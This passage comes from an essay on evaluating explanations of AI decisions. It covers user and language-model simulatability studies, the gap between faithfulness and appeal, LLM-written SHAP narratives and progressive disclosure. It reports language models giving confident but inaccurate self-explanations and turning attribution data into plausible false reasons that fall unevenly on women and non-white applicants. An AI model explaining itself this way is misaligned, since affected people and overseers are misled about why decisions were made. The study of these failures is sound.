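In a second experiment, people saw explanations from two models and chose the one they thought would work better. When one was the model with the odd rule, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, and the difference wasn't significant. When both models behaved more or less sensibly but one was clearly less accurate, they chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. González and colleagues recommend testing models of varying quality. They also suggest using invented subjects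 that people have no beliefs about, such as medicines for aliens, and giving people reasons not to rush, because time pressure makes them rely more on what they already believe.

### Keeping prior knowledge out of the test

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, designed their tests so that prior knowledge would help little. They ran 19 studies of programs that classify images, with 950 participants. Many of the images showed birds from 200 species, which most people can't tell apart, and the researchers hid the class names so that nobody could choose an answer by its name.

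The study tested four kinds of explanation. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of an image to examples from the training data. In the *agreement* task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the *distinction* task, they saw four possible predictions, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was right. The second task makes it harder to simply accept the model's prediction, because the four explanations support different answers.

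In the agreement task with birds, people believed most predictions whether they were right or wrong:

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. They didn't have a group without explanations, because with the class names hidden it would have had no relevant information. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the explanations made people believe the wrong predictions or people simply assumed that a computer is usually right. The difference between the two columns is more informative. It is only 3 to 20 points, so none of the explanations did much to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

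The distinction task gave a similar result. When the program's prediction was right, people picked the right answer 71.2% of the time with GradCAM and 45.6% with BagNet, compared with 25% for guessing. When the program was wrong, the figures fell to 26.4% and 32.0%.

Kim and colleagues also tested simulatability directly by asking participants which of four classes BagNet had chosen. BagNet always chooses the class with the most strongly coloured heatmap, so participants only had to find that one. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. These rates were probably low because the heatmaps looked so alike.

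After learning their scores, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood the explanations, but they still wanted explanations. On average, they said they would use a program without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

### Two results from 2026

Two studies of language models have measured the gain from explanations and reached different conclusions. Mayne and colleagues, whose results were positive, divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

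$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

In the test of 100 cases, explanations A and B both have a normalised gain of $(0.86-0.80)/(1-0.80)=0.30$, because each reduces total mistakes from 20 to 14.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on records from seven datasets, with features such as a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol. Each model made a yes-or-no decision about a record and explained it. Five other language models then predicted that model's decision on a second record that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers took both records in each of the 7,000 pairs from the same dataset, so the second record didn't contain an impossible combination of features.

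Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The normalised gain was between 11.0% and 36.5%. It also varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. For the models that Mayne and colleagues list, about 6% to 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong.

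Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, which they take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes still achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so much of the benefit seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for that answer. On these datasets, a plausible reason was often a good guide to what a model would do next.

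In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. They had another language model pick out unexpected responses and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 described a function called randomNum(max, min). With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The original names had apparently suggested that the inputs were a maximum and a minimum, which they were not.

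To test an explanation, Karvonen and colleagues showed a predictor the conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. The edits that made little or no difference were still plausible, because the investigating model had chosen to test them. Five language models of varying strength made the predictions, with and without explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

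These two models' usual explanations did not help any of the predictors. The researchers then trained both models to write reports like those from the earlier investigations, which listed causes and the experiments that supported them. These reports helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate.

Karvonen and colleagues say the trained models had learned to describe specific experiments confidently but were often wrong about the results. In a separate test that supports this, models judged disputes after the user had stated an opinion, then explained their verdicts. The trained Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of cases where it hadn't. A strong predictor can already learn a lot from the conversation, so believing such an explanation can reduce its accuracy more than a weak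 predictor's.

In this training, the model learned from reports on real experiments rather than from user ratings, but its explanations still became convincing more reliably than they became correct.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. Mayne and colleagues used simple decisions about structured records, while Karvonen and colleagues used unusual behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations. This seems likely to explain much of the difference. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour that seemed unexpected, so they mostly tested cases like the 20 unexpected ones out of 100, while Mayne and colleagues averaged over all kinds. Explanations could improve predictions on average and still fail when a model does something strange. Mayne and colleagues' results also vary widely between subjects, and they found no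 clear gain for some combinations of model and dataset.

The choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, since both studies included models from the Qwen 3 family and every one that Mayne and colleagues tested gave helpful explanations. The prediction tasks also differed. In one study, predictors had to say what a model would decide about a similar case, and in the other, whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could use one group of predictors to find the records on which a model behaves unexpectedly, then measure the gain on those records with a different group.

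### When a language model makes the predictions

In both studies the predictors were language models, which are much cheaper than people. Some evidence suggests that they give similar results. Chen and colleagues measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with people (0.486) almost as much as people agreed with each other (0.504). *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier user study with seven language models in place of the participants and reproduced most of its conclusions, though some models matched people better than others.

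A language model can agree with people on average without sharing the preconceptions of an explanation's intended audience. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concluded that simulated evaluation could not yet replace people, partly because cognitive biases affect human decisions. If the applicant expects lenders to go by income, a researcher wants to know whether the explanation corrects her, which a predictor without that expectation can't show.

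Language models can also predict a classifier's decisions from what they already know. In *ConSim* (2025), language models receive examples of a classifier's decisions along with explanations, and then predict its decisions on new texts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended this work and found that the models could predict well by classifying the texts on their own. On several datasets, they scored above 0.7 with only a task description and the class names.

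The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct class would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, it also had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The predictors apparently found some of the same texts misleading, and explanations improved their predictions only slightly. One task was to identify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons from short biographies. For this task, one explanation method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods had a mean score of 0.712.

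González and colleagues found much the same problem with people. In Poché and colleagues' tests, telling the predictor more clearly to imitate the classifier didn't solve the problem and generally lowered the scores.

ConSim's solution was to hide the class names, as Kim and colleagues did with people. The predictor then has to work out from the examples and explanations what "Class 1" means. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that only named the hidden class, such as "surgeon" for a biography the classifier had labelled as a surgeon's. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it scored higher than every real method of the same type. They recommend including an explanation like this in every test, so that researchers can see how much a method might gain by revealing the labels. They also recommend using several predictors and testing more of the classifier's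 mistakes, where knowing the right answer helps least.

The size of the gain also depends on how much the predictor could work out alone. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested a weaker and a stronger language model as predictors on altered StrategyQA questions. For example, they changed "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to ask about a sports car. Explanations written after the answer raised the weaker model's accuracy by 0.315 and the stronger model's by 0.156. On one type of question, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was only 0.405, worse than chance. It could apparently decline to guess, so part of its gain may have come from guessing more often.

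Hong and Roth also tested people. Participants saw a question and a "robot's" answer, predicted its answer to an altered question, and then predicted again with the robot's explanation. The researchers told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own. Hong and Roth report that the explanations improved people's predictions, which somewhat supports the positive results from language models. The study covered only 50 original questions, each with seven altered versions, and all the explanations came from GPT-4.

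A prediction test can also distinguish useful content from good writing. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model rewrote the most influential evidence for an answer as fluent text. The rewriting only very slightly improved another language model's predictions of the answers to altered questions. Readers might still have rated the fluent version higher on a questionnaire.

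Chen and colleagues suggest training models to write explanations that language-model predictors find more useful, and Mayne and colleagues say developers could use normalised gain in the same way. Such training would reward explanations that lead to correct predictions instead of explanations that people approve of. But an explanation that helps one predictor may not help another, and a model could learn to exploit a particular predictor's habits. A developer would need to test the explanations on predictors that weren't used in training, including some of the people who will read them. The developer would also need to score separately the cases those people would have got wrong without the explanations.

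## Separating the accurate account from its presentation

Prediction tests can find a misleading explanation only after someone has produced it. Herman also wanted to change how developers produce explanations, so that they could not trade accuracy for appeal without noticing. The main proposal has two steps. First, the developer builds the most faithful explanation its form allows, simplifying it only by using features that people can understand. Then the developer adapts it to users' preferences, knowledge and limits.

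Herman's example is a decision tree 40 levels deep, grown with the standard CART algorithm. A reader might have to answer 40 questions to follow one decision, so the developer removes everything below level 10. Herman notes that some researchers already simplify trees this way, and proposes making every other concession to users in a separate step too.

Herman reports no measurements of the cut, but a developer should measure how often the tree agrees with the model before and after it. The test needs new cases because such a deep tree can memorise the ones it was built from. Suppose the full tree agrees with the model on 970 of 1,000 new cases and the cut tree on 900. Using a tree at all loses 30 agreements, and the cut loses another 70. Some of those 70 losses may be avoidable. If another method found a ten-level tree that agreed on 930 cases, the size limit would account for at most 40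 of the 70.

She should also measure what readers gained from the cut. Suppose people correctly predict the model's decision in 650 cases with the full tree, which they find hard to follow, and in 850 with the cut tree. They have then learned more about the model from the cut tree, even though it is less faithful. If their predictions hadn't improved, the cut would have made the tree agree with the model in 70 fewer cases with no benefit to readers.

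In Herman's example, the second step doesn't change what the user receives. CART chooses each question without looking ahead, so a tree cut at level 10 is the same as one limited to ten levels from the start. The developer gains only a record of what is lost by limiting the tree.

That record matters more when the second step adapts the explanation to the audience's beliefs. In the loan example, replacing postcode with income raises disagreements with the bank's model from 0 to 60 in 1,000. A developer who looked only for an explanation that applicants liked might never have found the postcode rule to compare it with.

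Herman expects the separation to save money, since researchers could test the first step with formulas and keep user studies for the second. But people influence the first step too, because someone has to decide which features users can understand. If the bank left postcode off the list because applicants found it confusing, the most faithful explanation the list allowed might name income instead. The second step would then show no loss of faithfulness, and the developer would find the error only by comparing the first explanation with the model.

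### Writing users' traits into the objective

Herman's second proposal keeps a single step but includes users' traits explicitly in the formula that the explanation must optimise. Herman works through the example of user conviction and suggests that developers could set it separately for each feature or decision. For example, an applicant might have firm views about income but none about postcodes.

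Herman warns that the formula may omit relevant traits, that finding out what users know is costly, and that optimising for several goals is difficult. Traits are easy to miss because the ones that matter may differ between applications. A developer might allow for applicants' beliefs about income but forget that people trust percentages without asking how many cases they are based on. The developer's user studies would still favour rules with persuasive percentages drawn from few cases.

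Finding out what users know takes a lot of work because the conviction formula requires the output that the user expects for every input. The bank would have to question each applicant about a long list of imaginary borrowers, or assume that whole groups of applicants think alike.

A search with several goals may not find a reasonable explanation, and the developer must also decide how much each goal counts. Suppose one explanation has an error of 0.02 and 12 conditions, and another has an error of 0.06 and three conditions. If each condition adds a penalty of 0.004 to the error, the first explanation has the lower (better) total, 0.068 compared with 0.072. Raising the penalty to 0.005 makes the second one better, with a total of 0.075 compared with 0.080. The developer may have no good reason to prefer either penalty.

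Separating the steps makes this last problem easier, because the developer can see how faithful the explanation was before she compromised. It doesn't solve the other two, since she still has to know her users to adapt an explanation for them.

### Why adapt explanations at all?

The main reason to adapt an explanation is that people learn nothing from an account they can't follow. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) give the example of a loan applicant who receives a SHAP value of +0.135 and can't be expected to know what it means. They also point out that the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation. A table of attributions could be accurate but neither clear nor meaningful to them.

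Extra detail in an explanation can also hinder people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 100-person experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which larger explanations made people slower and less satisfied.

People usually explain things to each other by selecting a few causes, often those that explain why one thing happened rather than another. An applicant refused by a bank, for example, doesn't need to hear about facts she shares with everyone the bank approved. Leaving those out makes the explanation shorter without hiding anything she asked about.

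Users also differ in the explanations they prefer. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six kinds of explanation for decisions such as loans and medical diagnoses. One listed all the causes, while others compared the person with someone who had the opposite result, with their own past or with a hypothetical version of themselves. Contrastive explanations were not the most popular or the easiest to understand overall, and people's preferences depended on who they were and what the decision was about. The study asked people to rate written scenarios, so it measured what they valued and did not test what they learned about a model.

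Ahn and Alikhani also suggest that a short explanation may be especially satisfying when it matches what the user already believes. If so, selecting causes is useful but risky, because the developer could please users most by keeping the cause they expected.

### Turning attributions into prose

Many current systems follow something like Herman's two steps. SHAP or a similar method produces feature attributions, and a language model turns them into prose. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, make the separation explicit in XstrAI, a system that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke. It stores the prediction and the SHAP values in a record that later stages can't alter. For each audience (patients, clinicians or data scientists), one language model plans the explanation, another writes it, and a third compares it with the record and can send it back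 for revision up to twice.

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how much of the account from the first step remains after the second. They used the records of 400 people from four datasets on credit, employment and education, all of whom a model had classified unfavourably. Five language models received each person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, and explained the decision. Another language model then extracted each explanation's claims about those features so that the researchers could compare them with the SHAP table. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

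| Language model | Correct feature values | Correct direction of influence | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Even the weakest models usually copied the facts about the person correctly. They did much worse at identifying whether a fact had counted for or against the person, which guessing would get right half the time. In 86% of these mistakes, the language model presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such mistakes *plausible falsehoods*. In the employment data, for example, one to five years' experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than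 men had this much experience, so women received the false reason more often.

This closely resembles the drift that Herman feared, but it happened without anyone rating the explanations. The language models' expectations replaced the evidence. If users share those expectations, asking them which explanation they prefer is unlikely to correct the mistakes.

Checking and rewriting explanations can correct many of their mistakes. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with a batch of 100 explanations, chosen because it was the worst of four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each explanation with its SHAP table and rewrote those with mistakes. By Claude's own count, the number with mistakes fell from 30 to 3 after two rounds.

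He and Martens also tried adding a language model only to make the text more coherent. With two versions of this design, 28 and 25 explanations still had mistakes at the end, and the order of importance was less accurate than at the start. The added model sometimes suggested grouping similar features together, or even reversing a feature's influence to agree with common sense. The comparison with the simpler design isn't entirely fair, because that design stopped revising an explanation once it was correct, while the coherence designs kept rewriting it. But the results show that revising an accurate explanation for readability can make it less accurate.

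Both studies measured agreement with SHAP values, not with the model that made the prediction. If those values are misleading, prose that reports them accurately will repeat the error, so a developer has to check the values separately, with a measure that suits the explanation's purpose.

### How readers rate the prose

Readers seem to like these explanations, though not on every measure. In a study of 56 people in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants found a language model's explanations clearer and easier to use than those from LIME, another attribution method, but did not report understanding more. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) surveyed only seven people. Laypeople found SHAP charts easier to understand when text related the charts to the situation, while experts saw little difference. Musicco and colleagues used both language-model judges and a reader survey, and found that XstrAI's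 explanations for patients and clinicians did better than all 11 alternatives, but simpler prompts did better for data scientists.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a kind of prose that had scored highly for quality was also useful. The prose explained forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models stood in for readers, and the prose didn't significantly improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. On unusual inputs, it seemed to make them worse at noticing that a forecast was unreliable.

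At least one of the tasks was a weak test. The judges had to say which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the prose. But 29 of the 60 errors fell into the same range, so a judge who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time. Results from judges who do worse than that may not show whether an explanation helps. People might also use the prose differently than the judges did, especially if they can't read SHAP values.

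### When every statement is true

The second step can mislead without any false statement. The bank could write to the refused applicant: "You earn £22,000. We refused 90% of applicants earning under £25,000. You also live in a postcode associated with default." All three sentences are true, but the order and the word "also" suggest that income was the main reason. The same problem arises when a program chooses among true rules according to a user's preferences.

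He and Martens found a similar problem in a real explanation. It described four features in the right order of importance but introduced the last one with "most critically". The checker flagged the contradiction, but the resulting advice was to reorder the sentences, which were already in the right order, so the misleading phrase stayed. In XstrAI, the reviewer flagged a draft that listed all the main features under a heading about why the model had predicted a stroke, although two of them, hypertension and gender, had pushed the prediction the other way.

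A true statement can also displace more useful information. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained rejections from law school, it gave 38% of non-white applicants a disclaimer that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. The explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with the disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other features. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the model was given their race, and 28.0% when it wasn't. Accuracy scores for the top three features wouldn't show this loss.

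Those scores also don't measure what the developer left out before the language model started writing. Choosing three features from a longer list is a cut like Herman's, and how much the explanation loses depends on how much the other features mattered. *NEURON* (2026), which presents a system for clinical explanations, measures this. The features its explanations mentioned accounted for 94% of the total attribution. But an explanation can mention a feature and still get its influence wrong, so measuring coverage doesn't replace checking each statement.

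The second step therefore needs its own check of what the text states, what it leaves out and what readers conclude from it. To test what readers conclude, the bank could show the letter to people who expect lenders to go by income and ask them to predict whether a higher income would get the applicant approved. If most of them say yes, the letter is misleading, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

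### A short account first, with detail on request

Developers can offer both a short explanation and a complete one through *progressive disclosure*, in which the user sees a short account first and can ask for more. This would also let the user see the result of Herman's first step, which a developer might otherwise not share.

Springer and Whittaker (2018) give the idea some support in *Progressive Disclosure*. They built a program that estimated how positive or negative a person's writing was, using a simple model that gave weights to 600 words. One version showed only the overall estimate on a meter, while the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the estimate. Before using them, people expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. Afterwards, the 74 people in the analysis were evenly split over which version they preferred.

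Some of those who preferred the simple version found the colours distracting. Nearly a quarter preferred it because they mistakenly thought it took the whole text into account instead of individual words, although both versions used the same model. The colours also made visible mistakes that the simple version did not show. For example, one person's most negative thought depended on the word "isolated", which the program had marked as unimportant.

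In a second study, with 12 students, half saw the colours while they wrote and half could press a button to see them afterwards. In the interviews, some students said they wanted to see only the important words. One had assumed that the program compared the numbers of positive and negative words, but worked out from the colours that some words counted for more than others. Springer and Whittaker conclude that users may benefit from simple feedback at first, with the chance to learn more. The interviews make this plausible, but they don't show that students who asked for the colours understood the program better than those who saw them throughout.

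Springer and Whittaker also suggest that simple feedback may help because it hides possible errors. Hiding errors might keep users from losing confidence over small mistakes, but their program's errors were fairly large, averaging about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Users have good reason to be less confident in such a program, and hiding its errors from them is persuasion in Herman's sense.

Work by Nourani and colleagues, cited in the survey of user studies *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), suggests that people may form a more accurate picture of a model if they see a general explanation before detailed ones. But in *Better Together?* (2024), which divided explanations into levels of detail, several participants answered questions by intuition instead of looking for the information. The paper warns designers not to hide essential facts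 in the deeper levels.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants often didn't read explanations in detail, and that they paid more attention when something surprised them. This is a serious problem for progressive disclosure. An applicant who reads in the short account that the bank refused her because of her postcode may be surprised enough to ask for more. If she reads instead that her income was too low, as she expected, she has little reason to look further, even if the true reason is one click away.

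The short account therefore has to be accurate enough for someone who reads nothing else. For the applicant, it could say that the bank refused her because of her postcode and that a higher income would not have changed the decision. If she asked for more detail, she could see the full list of postcodes and how the bank chose them. To test this design, a researcher should measure how well people predict the model's decisions after reading only the short account.
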